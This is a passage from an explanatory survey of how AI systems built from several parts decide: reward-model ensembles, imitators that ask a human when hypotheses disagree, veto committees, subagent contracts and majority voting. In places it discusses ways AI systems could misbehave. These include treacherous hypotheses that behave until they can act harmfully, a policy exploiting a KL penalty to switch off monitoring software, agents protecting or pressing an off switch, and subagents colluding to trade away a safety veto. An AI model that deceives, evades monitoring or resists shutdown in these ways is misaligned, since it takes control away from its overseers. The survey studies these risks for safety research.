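Their main theorem concerns search. A system draws K candidate answers to a question and returns the one with the highest mean score. Suppose that large errors in that mean are no more common than they would be under a normal distribution with variance v. Then, on average,

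score of the chosen answer − its true quality ≤ √(2v ln K)

true quality of the best candidate − true quality of the chosen one ≤ 2√(2v ln K)

The first line leaves out constant offsets. The second holds because the system passes over the best candidate only if the difference in errors outweighs the difference in quality. The loss therefore can't exceed the gap between the largest and smallest errors among the candidates, and each of those extremes grows at most in proportion to √(ln K).

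For four models with an error variance of 1 and a correlation of 0.5, v is 0.625. The first bound is then about 2.1 for 32 candidates and 2.9 for 1,024. The risk therefore keeps growing with more search, but slowly. The theorem fits best-of-n sampling better than reinforcement learning, because repeated training can move the policy to answers where the errors no longer behave as assumed.

In simulations with 120 combinations of ensemble size, correlation and K, the average results never exceeded the bounds. The bounds were loose, though, since the average loss of quality was never more than 12% of its limit. Afrin and Shihab then tested five real reward models from three families on school mathematics problems, with 32 candidate solutions per problem from a small language model. At least one candidate was correct on 44 of the 120 test problems. Selecting by the mean score of all five reward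 models gave a correct solution on 12 of those 44, and selecting by the minimum score or with a disagreement penalty gave 13 each. Using only the model that had performed best on separate data gave 9. None of the rules was reliably better than the mean, but with so few correct solutions available, the test could have missed a moderate difference.

The ensemble chose correct solutions 2.8 percentage points more often than an average single model (95% interval 0.3 to 5.8), and it overstated the quality of its choices less.

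The paper also casts doubt on measuring errors against a gold model, a single stronger judge, because that judge's own random errors look exactly like an error shared by the whole ensemble. Two judges with unrelated errors would solve this, but they are hard to find. Two held-out reward models from different families ranked solutions to the mathematics problems somewhat similarly, with a correlation of 0.42. On open-ended questions the correlation was −0.21, so they tended to rank answers in opposite orders.

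Disagreement might still be useful for choosing training data, since the questions the reward models disagree on could be the ones worth learning from. Afrin and Shihab ran a small trial in which one copy of a 1.5-billion-parameter model trained on high-disagreement questions and another trained on a random selection of the same size. In three pairs of runs, a held-out judge scored the high-disagreement copy higher by 0.035, 0.033 and 0.002. The average gain was 0.023, with a 95% interval from −0.023 to 0.069. This isn't reliable evidence of a benefit, but it doesn't rule one out. With only three pairs, the two-sided test they used can't give a p-value below 0.25, however consistent the results are. They also cite a 2022 study by Gleave and Irving, in which selecting data by ensemble uncertainty did no better than random selection.

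### Asking when hypotheses disagree

Under all of these rules, the system must still pick one of its answers, even if the reward models disagree about every one. A system that can ask a person has another option. In *Fully General Online Imitation Learning*, Cohen, Hutter and Nanda (2021) designed a scheme for deciding when to ask. It applies to a program (the imitator) that learns to act as a particular person (the demonstrator) would.

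Earlier theory about imitation assumed that the learner could start again after a mistake, like a driver who gets a new car after every crash. Cohen and colleagues drop that assumption, so the imitator has to avoid disasters while it is still learning. It works as follows:

1. The imitator keeps a list of hypotheses about the demonstrator. Each hypothesis gives a probability for every possible action in every situation, and has a weight that reflects how well it has predicted the demonstrator so far.
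2. At each step the imitator selects the leading hypotheses. Going down the list from the heaviest, a hypothesis qualifies if its weight is at least a fraction α of the total weight down to and including itself. A smaller α lets in more hypotheses.
3. The imitator gives each action the lowest probability that any leading hypothesis assigns to it.
4. These minimum probabilities may add up to less than 1. With the remaining probability, the imitator asks the demonstrator to choose the action, and updates the weights on the result.

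Suppose two leading hypotheses predict how an administrator will handle a warning about disk space. One gives an 80% chance of deleting old logs and a 20% chance of buying more storage, while the other gives 60% and 40%. The imitator takes each action with the lower of its two probabilities, so it deletes logs 60% of the time, buys storage 20% of the time and asks the remaining 20%. If both hypotheses gave 50% to each action, it would be quite unsure what the administrator would do, but it would never ask, because it asks only when the hypotheses disagree.

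Taking the minimum protects against harmful actions as long as the true hypothesis is among the leading ones. If the administrator would never delete the customer database, the true hypothesis gives that action a probability of zero, so the minimum is also zero, whatever the other hypotheses predict. In effect, any leading hypothesis can block an action, although the hypotheses are rival predictions about one person and not subagents with different goals.

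Cohen and colleagues illustrate the scheme with a simulated travel agent who recommends restaurants to three clients. Each recommendation has four yes-or-no features, such as whether the restaurant has a Michelin star, and a client leaves if the recommendations clearly stop matching their tastes. The imitator began with about half a million hypotheses. Over 20 runs of 32,768 steps each, it asked for help an average of about 487 times per run, and no client left. Clients wanted a recommendation at about three in eight steps, so the imitator asked for help with roughly 4% of requests.

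### The guarantee and what it assumes

Let w be the weight that the imitator gives the true hypothesis at the start, and let θ be the probability of asking at a given step. Cohen and colleagues prove three main things:

- The true hypothesis stays among the leading ones forever with a probability of at least 1 − α/w. If α is a thousandth of w, that is at least 99.9%.
- The expected sum of θ³ over all steps is at most |A| × (24/w + 12)/α³, where |A| is the number of possible actions. Because the sum is finite, θ must shrink towards zero, though the imitator may never stop asking completely.
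- If an event would have been extremely unlikely with the demonstrator always in control, it is also unlikely with the imitator in control, provided that the true hypothesis stays among the leading ones.

The last result depends on the imitator's requests becoming rare. In the disk-space example, suppose the 80/20 hypothesis is true. The imitator buys storage 20% of the time on its own, and the administrator also chooses to buy it 20% of the times the imitator asks. These requests add 4 percentage points, so the total is 24% instead of 20%. If the imitator kept asking this often, small increases like this could add up over a long run.

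The guarantee is numerically weak. With equal starting weights, the limit on the sum of θ³ in the restaurant example would be about 2 × 10⁵⁰. The sum can't exceed 32,768, the number of steps in a run, so the theorem gives no useful limit for a run of that length. The simulation, rather than the theorem, provides the evidence that the imitator rarely asks. The limit on unlikely events also tightens slowly as the events become rarer.

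The theorems assume the true model of the demonstrator is one of the hypotheses. Cohen and colleagues acknowledge that this is often unrealistic, since a program's model of a person will always differ somewhat from the person. They think the scheme would plausibly still work if the closest hypothesis also made disasters unlikely, but they do not prove it. The designer must also set α well below w without knowing w, and Cohen and colleagues offer no general method for estimating it.

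### Why an average of hypotheses is less safe

A more familiar kind of imitator takes a weighted average of its hypotheses' predictions instead of the minimum. The difference matters when developers use an imitator to restrain another system. Reinforcement learning for language models usually includes a KL penalty that keeps the model close to a base model trained to imitate human writing. *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* (Cohen, Bengio and colleagues, 2024) shows how this restraint could fail with a very capable policy.

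Suppose something happens that the imitator has never seen. Hypotheses with 99.9% of the weight assign probability 0 to a person switching off the monitoring software, and one with the remaining 0.1% assigns it probability 1. The average probability is 0.001, so a policy that switches off the monitoring incurs a KL penalty of ln(1,000), or about 6.9. Only the odd hypothesis allowed that action, so it then gets all the weight, and the policy can follow the rest of its predictions without further penalty. Under the minimum rule, if any of the leading hypotheses assigned the action probability 0, its overall probability would be zero and the penalty would be infinite.

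The paper's theorem generalises this example. An ideal averaging imitator averages over every computable hypothesis and gives more weight to simple ones. Some of these hypotheses describe a person who behaves normally until a certain new event and then pursues the policy's reward as effectively as possible. If the event and the reward are simple to describe, such a hypothesis is only a little more complex than one in which the person always behaves normally, so it has enough weight for the policy to exploit. More training data helps very little, because simple events that have never happened before keep occurring.

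Today's systems are too weak to show the full failure. When the researchers fine-tuned a language model against a base model, Mixtral 8x7B, the base model gave some probability to simple behaviours and the fine-tuned model exploited this. They describe the results as bad but not catastrophic. They propose replacing the base model with an imitator that asks for help. Nobody has tested this, because the exact scheme requires far too much computation and no good approximation exists yet.

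### Hypotheses that wait to do harm

Cohen presented the asking scheme to AI safety researchers in *Formal Solution to the Inner Alignment Problem* (2021), a forum post under the name michaelcohen. The inner alignment problem is that training may produce a model with its own goals, which performs well until it has a chance to pursue them. In the imitation scheme, such a model would be a treacherous hypothesis, which predicts the demonstrator correctly for a long time and then predicts a harmful action when that suits its goals. The minimum rule blocks that action as long as the leading hypotheses also include one that still predicts the demonstrator correctly.

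Paul Christiano objected that the imitator might have to ask too often. Suppose there are a thousand hypotheses, only one of them true, and a thousand decisions. On one decision, all 999 false hypotheses predict the same catastrophic action. On each of the others, a single false hypothesis disagrees with the rest, which are correct. The imitator sees the same split on every decision, one hypothesis against 999, so it has to ask every time. The number of questions would grow in proportion to 1/w, and for a realistic model of a human, w would be astronomically small.

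Cohen accepted the example and added that his own limit was even worse, but he thought the situation was unrealistic. Most false hypotheses about a person make wrong predictions early and often, so ordinary observations should eliminate them quickly. After that, the important quantity is the weight of the treacherous hypotheses relative to the true one.

Vanessa Kosoy supported this with a sketch of a simpler scheme, for two actions and a demonstrator who never acts at random. The treacherous hypotheses have a total weight of at most ε, and the true one has a weight of at least δ. The imitator acts only if all surviving hypotheses agree, or if one action leads the other by more than ε, so that the treacherous hypotheses can't have decided the result. Otherwise it asks the demonstrator. At first each question eliminates about half of the remaining weight, and later each one eliminates at least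 one hypothesis with a weight of δ or more. The number of questions is therefore roughly log(1/ε) + ε/δ.

Christiano agreed this settled the matter for such demonstrators if ε/δ is small, but thought the ratio could well be 2¹⁰⁰ or more. They disagreed about which kind of hypothesis is simpler, since simpler ones start with more weight. Cohen argued that a treacherous model has to compute both what the demonstrator would do and when to betray, so it should be more complex. Christiano replied that a program can be shorter than one of its own parts. For example, a short program might search for a good model of the demonstrator and then run it. Neither side proved its case. In *Imitation Learning is Probably Existentially Safe*, Cohen and Hutter (2025) have since disputed six published arguments that advanced imitators pose an extinction risk, including one about this kind of deception.

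Evan Hubinger first objected that the scheme assumed away the problem by treating the trained model as a perfect reasoner. He withdrew this objection after Rohin Shah pointed out that the ideal reasoning represents the training process, which selects among models that may have goals of their own. But Hubinger still doubted that training could supply the leading hypotheses in practice. It usually produces one network, and networks from the same training process tend to behave alike. Kosoy suggested training a population of networks from different starting points and checking how well they agree.

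The later experiments on reward models give Hubinger's doubt some support. The models in Eisenstein and colleagues' ensembles had different starting points, even in pretraining, and still agreed on bad answers. A group of imitators with the same weakness would not ask for help in such cases.

Another way to deal with this is to ask for help in unfamiliar situations, even if the hypotheses agree. An algorithm in *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (2025) also asks when the current situation is too far from every earlier one in which its human mentor took the proposed action. The paper proves limits for sets of possible policies that are not too complex. This trigger could catch errors that all the hypotheses share, but only if its distance measure reflects the differences that matter. For example, two server moves may look almost identical in the logs even though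 only one has a working backup.

Asking also has to be safe. Kosoy assumed this in her sketch but said the assumption deserved to be questioned, and Christiano worried that many well-behaved systems might all stop to ask at once. Waiting for an answer is usually safe for a company that can leave its records on the old server until an administrator wakes up, but not for a car in fast traffic.

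## Requiring unanimity: committees whose members can veto

A system can also let each of its parts veto any change that the part ranks below the current state. This resembles taking the minimum of several reward models' scores, but it does not need a common scale. Suppose two parts give the current option scores of 1 and 9, and a proposed option scores of 2 and 2. A system that maximises its lowest score would switch to the proposal. A committee with vetoes would keep the current option because its second member ranks the proposal lower, whatever scale that member uses. The committee does need a starting point, because its members vote on departures from the current state.

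### The agent that keeps its pizza

Researchers who model advanced AI systems as utility maximisers often appeal to coherence theorems. These theorems show that, under various assumptions, a system either acts as if it maximised some utility function or wastes resources. John Wentworth's *Why Subagents?* (2019) describes an agent that seems to do neither. It prefers a pizza with both pepperoni and mushroom to a pizza with only one of them, and prefers either topping to plain cheese, but it won't swap pepperoni for mushroom or mushroom for pepperoni.

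The agent refuses to swap mushroom for pepperoni or pepperoni for mushroom, and no single utility function describes this behaviour. If one topping had the higher utility, the agent would give up the other for it. If the two were equal, it would be indifferent and would accept a free swap in either direction. An observer could still write down a function that respects only the preferences the agent does have, with pepperoni at 1 and mushroom at 2, or the other way round. Wentworth objects that this treats the gap as an undiscovered preference, when the agent may really prefer to stay where it is.

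The agent is nevertheless hard to exploit. To drain its money, a trader would have to take it through a series of swaps, charging a little for each, and end with the pizza it had at the start. But the agent pays only for swaps that add a topping, so it would never pay for the swaps needed to get back to that pizza.

Two utility maximisers with vetoes behave in the same way. One member gives a pizza 1 point if it has pepperoni and 0 otherwise, and the other does the same for mushroom. Both accept a change from cheese to pepperoni, since the first member gains and the second loses nothing. The first member would lose a point in a change from pepperoni to mushroom, so it vetoes that change, and the second member vetoes the reverse.

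Wentworth argues that a committee of this kind can reproduce any preferences over a finite number of options, provided they contain no cycles. The method assigns each option a utility for each member, so that the system prefers one option to another exactly when the first has higher utility for every member. The smallest number of members that works is called the order dimension, which is two for the pizzas. Wentworth did not deal with gambles, but a theorem by Richard Bradley does, and Petersen (2023) draws on it in *Invulnerable Incomplete Preferences*. Under this theorem, each agent in a broad class with incomplete preferences corresponds to a set of maximisers, each with its own probabilities and values.

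The same method covers preferences that depend on history. Someone may prefer New York to Boston after arriving from Washington, but Boston to New York after arriving from Philadelphia. These preferences are consistent if "New York via Washington" and "New York via Philadelphia" count as two different states. The traveller can't get from one to the other, so the preferences can leave them unranked. Wentworth's main example is a financial market, where the hidden part of the state is how much each trader owns. Two markets with the same prices can respond differently to the same offer because wealth is distributed differently among their traders.

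### Does the work come from the subagents or the vetoes?

One reader of Wentworth's post worked through more examples and concluded that the explanation depended entirely on the unanimity requirement. Subagents that decide in some other way can produce almost any pattern of choices, including cycles, so having subagents explains very little by itself. Wentworth agreed that the explanation depends mostly on how the subagents interact. He added that some systems act like unanimous committees without looking like them. In a market, for example, each trader can refuse any deal that affects their own goods.

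Given this objection, an observer who sees a system keep its current state unless a change is clearly better cannot infer that it contains two members with vetoes, since it may be a single program with one cautious rule. Wentworth conjectures that evolved systems are likely to contain real subagents, because a small random change to a committee yields another committee, which still avoids cycles, while a small change to most other designs would introduce some waste. *Why Subagents?* also suggests that human behaviour approximates a committee of maximisers, and some researchers think that goals inside a trained network bargain in a similar way.

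### What a veto protects

Two agents might jointly decide what share of a software project's time goes to testing. One wants 20% and the other 40%, and each prefers a share closer to its own figure. If the share is now 30%, any change makes one of them worse off, so that agent vetoes it. The same is true of any starting share from 20% to 40%. If the agents instead wanted 10% and 60%, no share from 10% to 60% would change.

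When agents' preferences are further apart, there are also fewer changes they would all accept. From a starting point of 70%, an agent that wants 20% and one that wants 40% would both accept any share between 10% and 70%. If they instead wanted 10% and 60%, they would both accept only a share between 50% and 70%. Adding a third agent that wants 30% to the second pair would not narrow this range, because any change that brings the share closer to both 10% and 60% also brings it closer to 30%. On a single scale like this one, how far apart the members' preferences are therefore matters more than how many members there are.

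A committee with vetoes should do well on the duration test of value stability, since nothing changes during a long task unless every member accepts it. It does worse on repetition, because its answer depends on where it starts. As long as their members want 10% and 60%, two otherwise identical committees that start at 15% and 55% will give different answers to the same question. Under optimisation pressure, a committee has the same weakness as an ensemble, since no member will veto a plan that exploits a flaw they all share.

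### Evidence from governments

In *Decision Making in Political Systems*, the political scientist George Tsebelis (1995) builds a general theory of government around veto players, the individuals or groups who must agree before the status quo can change. Some are institutions, such as a president or a chamber of parliament, and others are parties in a governing coalition. He argues that policy changes less when there are more veto players, when their positions are further apart, and when each is more united internally. He also uses the theory to predict which governments and regimes will be unstable, so a committee can be unstable even when its policy is stable.

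Tsebelis tested the theory in *Veto Players and Law Production in Parliamentary Democracies* (1999). He studied 75 significant laws on working time and conditions that 15 Western European countries passed between 1981 and 1991. Governments whose parties were ideologically further apart produced fewer of these laws. But when he analysed different types of government separately, the effect was statistically significant only for minimal winning cabinets, which are coalitions that would lose their parliamentary majority if any party left.

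In *Veto player theory and reform making in Western Europe*, Angelova, Bäck and colleagues (2017) repeated the test with far more data. They read more than 1,000 country reports and recorded about 5,600 important reforms to social, labour, economic and tax policy in 13 countries over 20 years. When they analysed all governments together, they found no support for the theory. In minimal winning cabinets, however, greater distance between the most extreme parties significantly reduced the number of reforms.

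A plausible reason is that parties in other types of government don't hold real vetoes. An oversized coalition has more parties than it needs, so the others can outvote any party they don't need. A minority government needs votes from the opposition, so agreement among its own parties isn't enough. The theory holds best where every member's consent is necessary and their joint consent is sufficient. A reviewer in an agent team likewise has no real veto if the coordinating agent is free to ignore it.

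The earlier evidence that Angelova and colleagues review is also mixed. In 19 wealthy countries between 1973 and 1990, budgets changed less when veto players were further apart. A study of Irish legislation from 1949 to 2000 found only a marginal effect, and a study of whether 17 democracies ratified international labour conventions found none.

Vetoes protect bad starting points as well as good ones. Angelova and colleagues cite research in which countries with many veto players tended to keep their existing budget deficits and inflation rates, whether high or low. In the software project, someone might mistype the testing share as 12%. If one agent wants 10% and the other wants 60%, they would never correct the error, because the first would veto any substantial increase. Whoever chooses the starting point can therefore have more influence than any of the members.

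A shock can still lead such a committee to change the status quo. If a security breach makes the two agents prefer 30% and 70%, both will vote to raise the share from 12%. Angelova and colleagues found that governments passed more reforms when the economy was doing badly. The reason may be similar, since even parties that disagree may all come to dislike the status quo in a crisis.

### A contract that removes the vetoes

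Wentworth later decided that his original argument was wrong. In *Why Not Subagents?*, Wentworth and Lorell (2023) argue that a committee with vetoes is wasteful because it passes up gains its members could get by making deals. They credit the point to Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute.

A system might have one part that cares about speed and another that cares about caution. Swap X would move the company's servers tonight, which is worth +3 to the speed part and −1 to the caution part. Swap Y would add a full test of the backups, which is worth −1 to the speed part and +3 to the caution part. If the swaps come up separately, the caution part vetoes X and the speed part vetoes Y. If the parts sign a contract to accept both, each has a net gain of 2. They can agree to this without a common scale, because each part compares only its own gain with its own loss.

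Offers usually arrive by chance, which makes the contract harder to write. Wentworth and Lorell use themselves as an example, sharing a pizza with these utilities:

| Topping | Lorell | Wentworth |
|---|---|---|
| Sausage | 4 | 4 |
| Anchovy | 3 | 1 |
| Pepperoni | 2 | 3 |
| Mushroom | 1 | 2 |
| Cheese | 0 | 0 |

Both like pepperoni better than mushroom. But Wentworth vetoes a change from mushroom to anchovy, and Lorell vetoes a change from anchovy to pepperoni.

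Suppose they expect to share 80 pizzas. Twenty start as mushroom and come with an offer of anchovy, and 60 start as anchovy and come with an offer of pepperoni. If both waive their vetoes, Lorell ends up worse off, because he gives up anchovy far more often than he gains it. Wentworth and Lorell solve this by letting chance decide who waives a veto. Here, Wentworth waives his for certain, and a random draw when they sign gives Lorell a one-in-three chance of having to waive his. The last row of the table shows the expected results.

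| Agreement | Mushroom | Anchovy | Pepperoni | Lorell's total | Wentworth's total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both keep their vetoes | 20 | 60 | 0 | 200 | 100 |
| Both waive them | 0 | 20 | 60 | 180 | 200 |
| Lorell waives with probability 1/3 | 0 | 60 | 20 | 220 | 120 |

The expected number of anchovy pizzas stays the same, and 20 mushroom pizzas become pepperoni, which both prefer. But the contract has to be binding, because whichever way the draw goes, one of them has a reason to back out. If the draw makes Lorell waive his veto, his total is 180, and he would have done better without the contract. If it doesn't, all 80 pizzas end up as anchovy and Wentworth gets only 80.

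Wentworth and Lorell generalise this to any system with "strongly incomplete" preferences, in which the system prefers one option to another but can't rank a third against either. Pepperoni, mushroom and anchovy are such a trio. They argue that a suitable random contract can always replace some of the worse option with the better one without changing how often the third occurs. If a system has no such trio, its unranked options fall into groups, and it prefers every option in a higher group to every option in a lower one. Numbering the groups from worst to best gives a utility function. If they are right, members will keep finding deals worth making until the committee acts like a single maximiser. Wentworth and Lorell present this as an intuitive case and leave a rigorous proof to others.

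The merged system pursues a compromise between its members' goals, such as a weighted sum of their utilities, and the terms of the deal decide how much each member counts. The merger ends the disagreement that protected the current state. The new goal may be quite stable, but the designers may never have wanted the change. If they gave the caution part a veto to keep the servers where they were, a deal that moves the servers defeats that purpose, even if its terms are good for the caution part.

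One reader suggested to Wentworth that, as a safety measure, a committee could include a member that vetoes every plan that would stop people from using the off switch. Wentworth replied that this member would itself be a utility maximiser, so someone would first have to write a utility function that makes it leave the switch alone, which is the original problem. Even if someone managed that, the member might trade away its veto on some plans in return for concessions on others.

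### When the members can make a deal

The contract depends on what the members know and can do. The members in Wentworth and Lorell's model are inconsistent, because they ignore the future when they vote on a swap but plan for it when they sign the contract. This makes sense if something outside the committee does the planning, such as a designer or a training process that adjusts the members' preferences before the system goes into use. Otherwise, the members would have to look ahead when they vote too. What they would accept would then change as they learned more, so instead of a fixed ranking, they would have to commit to a policy for responding to new information.

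The parts also need similar beliefs about which offers will come. Suppose that only one of X and Y will come up, and the parts must sign before they know which. A part that gives its favourite swap a probability of p expects the contract to be worth 3p − (1 − p), or 4p − 1, so it signs if p is above one quarter. If both parts think the swaps are equally likely, each expects to gain 1. If each is 90% sure that the other's favourite will come up, each expects to lose 0.6, and neither signs. Wentworth and Lorell point out that parts with different beliefs could bet with one another instead, which might rescue the argument.

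Finally, the members have to agree on how to divide the gains, and negotiations can fail. Drawing up a contract may also take more effort than it is worth, especially if members can hide how much they want something.

Soares and Wentworth had argued earlier about whether real systems meet these conditions. In one of their examples, a market with two traders, Alice and Bob, receives two offers. One would take a pepper from Alice and give Bob two mushrooms, and the other would give Alice three peppers and take two mushrooms from Bob. Each trader refuses the offer that would take goods from them, so the market turns both down. Soares replied that competent traders would accept both offers and have Alice give Bob one pepper, leaving each with an extra pepper. If they couldn't pass goods to each other, they could still agree in advance to accept whatever offers came, as long as each had a fair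 chance of being the one to gain.

Wentworth answered that the pancreas and the thalamus do not make side deals over the body's energy supply. Soares accepted this, and agreed that many existing systems are worse at taking sure gains than at avoiding sure losses. But his claim was about highly capable members, who would look hard for any arrangement that made them all better off. He also conceded that the members' utility functions don't determine how to split the gains, so the members would need some shared idea of what is fair.

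In real markets and governments, these deals often seem hard to arrange. Wentworth and Lorell note that most economists deny that real markets act like a single maximiser. If the economists are right, someone should be able to earn money by arranging the missing contracts. Coalition parties are experienced negotiators and can trade a concession on taxes for one on pensions, yet Angelova and colleagues found fewer reforms where parties with real vetoes were far apart. This is only indirect evidence, since there may have been no package that all the parties would have liked.

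Teams of AI agents may find it easier to make deals. Copies of one model are likely to have similar beliefs, and agents can exchange proposals quickly, although it's less clear how they would bind themselves to a deal. A designer who wants the vetoes to last could use members that judge each proposal separately, with no memory of earlier votes and no way to communicate. But the team would then turn down X and Y even when accepting both would benefit every member.

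### Vetoing steps or vetoing plans

The dispute matters for the philosopher Elliott Thornley's proposal about AI systems that let people shut them down. Thornley wants an agent that has no preference between being shut down earlier or later, so that it has no reason to spend resources on protecting the off switch or pressing it. These gaps in its preferences have to last, so the proposal may fail if capable agents tend to fill them in, as Wentworth and Lorell argue.

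Thornley replied that they had considered only one way of acting on incomplete preferences, refusing any swap to an option that some utility function ranks below the current one. He suggested another, the Caprice Rule, which applies to whole sequences of swaps. The agent rules out a sequence if another available sequence is at least as good by every one of its utility functions and better by at least one. It then chooses arbitrarily among the rest. An agent that has mushroom and knows it can swap to anchovy and then to pepperoni won't stay with mushroom. It can get the benefit of the contract without signing one, and its preferences remain incomplete.

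Thornley argued that if the agent can't foresee the later offer, it won't know that it missed anything, so it will have no reason to change its preferences. He accepted that a far-sighted designer or training process might complete a short-sighted agent's preferences. But that would be the designer's choice, and a designer who wanted the preferences to stay incomplete could try to keep them that way.

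Wentworth objected that even an agent that plans ahead seldom knows which offers are coming. Thornley answered that the agent can treat the uncertainty as part of the option. If there is a 50% chance that an offer of pepperoni will follow the anchovy, the agent compares keeping its mushroom with a gamble between anchovy and pepperoni. It takes the gamble if it prefers that to the mushroom, and it may choose either if it can't rank the two.

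This reply shows that an agent can have incomplete preferences without wasting opportunities, but the Caprice Rule doesn't preserve what made the veto attractive. An agent that expects both X and Y has four plans, with these results for its two utility functions:

| Plan | Speed | Caution |
|---|---|---|
| Accept neither | 0 | 0 |
| Accept only X | 3 | −1 |
| Accept only Y | −1 | 3 |
| Accept both | 2 | 2 |

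The rule excludes only the plan of accepting neither, which is worse than accepting both by either measure. The agent may therefore accept X alone and end up worse on caution than it started. A caution part with a veto would have blocked this. The current state is no longer protected, and because the choice among the other three plans is arbitrary, two runs of the same system may do different things.

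Petersen formalized the idea with a similar rule called Dynamic Strong Maximality. He proved that an agent that follows it and plans ahead will neither accept a sure loss nor pass up a sure gain, even under uncertainty. He then asked whether a long series of choices might gradually complete the agent's preferences, an effect he calls trammelling. In a setting without chance events, he showed that trammelling doesn't happen when the agent discovers that it has more choices to make but no new options. If new options appear, some gaps in its preferences can close in practice, but others always remain. The proof that some gaps remain assumes that if two options can each be ranked against a third, they can be ranked against each other. The pizza menu violates this assumption, because mushroom and anchovy both rank above cheese but can't be ranked against each other.

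In the discussion under Petersen's post, Wentworth objected that such an agent chooses a plan at the start and from then on acts as if its preferences were complete. For shutdown, the important question is whether the agent will spend resources to influence the button, and its initial plan might include doing so. Petersen's answer resembles his example of a mule that can't compare a bale of hay with a bucket of water. Once the mule sets off towards the hay, its destination is predictable, but it might go to the water the next day, so its walk doesn't reveal a preference for hay. He added that his rule was not meant to make an agent safe to shut down on its own, and that Thornley's proposal includes further requirements.

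Both descriptions can be correct about value stability. An agent that picks a plan arbitrarily and then follows it behaves consistently during one long task but unpredictably from one run to the next.

Petersen's theorems are about a single agent whose preferences have gaps. He pointed out that building such an agent out of several subagents is a different project, and he considered collusion between the subagents the major initial hurdle. His results and Thornley's rule therefore don't show that a committee of separate members would keep its vetoes once the members could make deals.

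Thornley also found what he called a serious limitation in the case of a single agent. An agent that prefers x to y has a reason to resist losing that preference, like the chess agent that declines to replace its utility function, but an agent with no preference between x and y has no reason to resist gaining one. If someone gave it a preference for x, it would choose x, which is acceptable by its present standards. Thornley hoped to overcome this by training agents to value their existing pattern of preferences, but said he wouldn't want to rely on that.

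## Majority voting: cycles and control of the agenda

A team can decide by majority vote, so that no single member can block a change as it could with a veto. But one majority can prefer A to B, another B to C, and a third C to A. The outcome then depends on which options are put to a vote and in what order.

### A cycle among three plans

Suppose three agents must choose a plan for the company's customer records. Plan A moves them tonight without a test, plan B tests the backup and moves them next week, and plan C leaves them on the old server.

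- The speed agent wants the records moved soon, so it ranks the plans A, B, C.
- The caution agent would rather stay put than move without a test, so it ranks them B, C, A.
- The budget agent likes staying because it costs nothing, and a test adds to the cost of moving, so it ranks them C, A, B.

The speed and budget agents prefer A to B, the speed and caution agents prefer B to C, and the caution and budget agents prefer C to A. Every plan loses to one of the others by two votes to one. This pattern is called a Condorcet cycle, after the 18th-century French mathematician who described it.

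If the team votes on two plans and then puts the winner against the third, the order decides the result:

| First vote | Winner | Second vote | Final choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| A against B | A | A against C | C |
| B against C | B | B against A | A |
| A against C | C | C against B | B |

The plan that enters last always wins. Someone who saw the team choose A on Monday and C on Tuesday might think its goal had changed, although no agent had changed its mind. If the agents can reopen the question every night, they may never settle on a plan. Rubinstein (1980), in *Stability of Decision Systems under Majority Rule*, notes that a system with no equilibrium may cycle forever. The team might pay a small fee for each change and end up where it started, which the pizza committee with vetoes would never do.

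An agent that knows the order of the votes can gain by voting against its own ranking. If A faces B first, honest voting leads to C, the speed agent's last choice. If the speed agent votes for B, B wins the first vote and then beats C. *Do Large Language Model Voters Strategize?* (2026) offers a test of whether language models find such ballots, by comparing the ballot a model casts with the outcome of every ballot it could have cast.

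### How common cycles are

If three agents rank three plans at random, 12 of the 216 possible combinations of rankings (5.6%) produce a cycle. Real preferences aren't random, and parts with different jobs may disagree more often. *Beyond Arrow* (2026) treats measures of language models, such as accuracy, running time and length of output, as voters that rank the models. It reports at least one cycle in 51 of the 57 subjects in the MMLU test. A subject counted if any three of the six measures produced a cycle among any three models, so the result shows that cycles are easy to find but doesn't show that a typical vote produces one.

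Cycles also limit what a reward model can learn. It gives each answer a single score, so if A scores above B and B above C, A must score above C. *Statistical Impossibility and Possibility of Aligning LLMs with Human Preferences* (2025) proves that a reward model can capture a group's preferences over a set of answers only if those preferences contain no Condorcet cycle. A reward model trained on the three agents' votes would get at least one pair of plans wrong.

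The agents in the example have clear rankings, but language models may not. Wasson, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Do large language models rank moral values?*, gave five models pairs of moral violations and asked which was worse, using 12 sets of pairs for each model. In 36 of the 60 sets, a single ranking agreed with the model's more likely choice on every pair. Only 8 sets had a ranking that predicted every choice with a probability of at least 90%. Swapping which violation came first changed the ranking, or the way the choices failed to form one, in 26 of 30 comparisons.

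When Wasson and colleagues averaged each model's choices over all 12 sets, four of the five models appeared to have a neat ranking, but that ranking matched none of those from the individual sets. Averaging can therefore hide instability in the parts, while voting can make the whole unstable even when each part is consistent. The models answered without reasoning first, and might be more stable if they could.

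### Leading a committee almost anywhere

Cycles don't arise when the options lie on one scale and each member prefers those closer to its own ideal. If three agents want to spend 20%, 30% and 40% of a project's time on testing, 30% beats every other share, because at least two of the three would vote for it over any alternative.

This protection usually disappears with a second dimension. Suppose the agents also have to decide how much time to spend on documentation. In weekly hours of testing and documentation, the first agent wants (20, 20), the second (30, 20) and the third (20, 30). Each votes for whichever proposal is closer to its ideal, measured in a straight line. The team starts at (23, 23), and the coordinating agent makes three proposals in turn:

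| Hours of testing and documentation | First agent's distance | Second agent's distance | Third agent's distance | Who votes for it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (23, 23) | 4.2 | 7.6 | 7.6 | Starting point |
| (26, 26) | 8.5 | 7.2 | 7.2 | Second and third |
| (26, 15) | 7.8 | 6.4 | 16.2 | First and second |
| (15, 15) | 7.1 | 15.8 | 15.8 | First and third |

Every proposal wins by two votes to one, yet all three agents end up further from their ideals than they were at the start.

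McKelvey's *Intransitivities in multidimensional voting models and some implications for agenda control* (1976) showed that if every option loses to some other option in a majority vote, a chain of majority votes leads from any option to any other. With two or more dimensions, an unbeaten option exists only if the members' ideals happen to balance, for example when they lie in opposite pairs around one central member. The 1976 proof assumed that members prefer options closer to their ideals, as in the table. McKelvey's *General Conditions for Global Intransitivities in Formal Voting Models* (1979) extended the result to much more general preferences. Whoever sets the agenda can usually lead the group to almost any option, including ones that every member likes less than another available option.

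The theorem assumes that the agenda setter knows the members' preferences perfectly and that the members never look ahead. The setter must also be able to stop the voting, since otherwise all three agents would vote to go back from (15, 15) to (23, 23). Feld, Grofman and Miller argue in *Limits on Agenda Control* that it is much easier to move a committee towards the centre of its members' ideals than away from it, so plausible agendas will probably end near the middle. The forum post *Agenda Manipulation* suggests that the theory may apply better to machines than to people, whose preferences may be more complicated than the models assume.

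### One proposer and three votes

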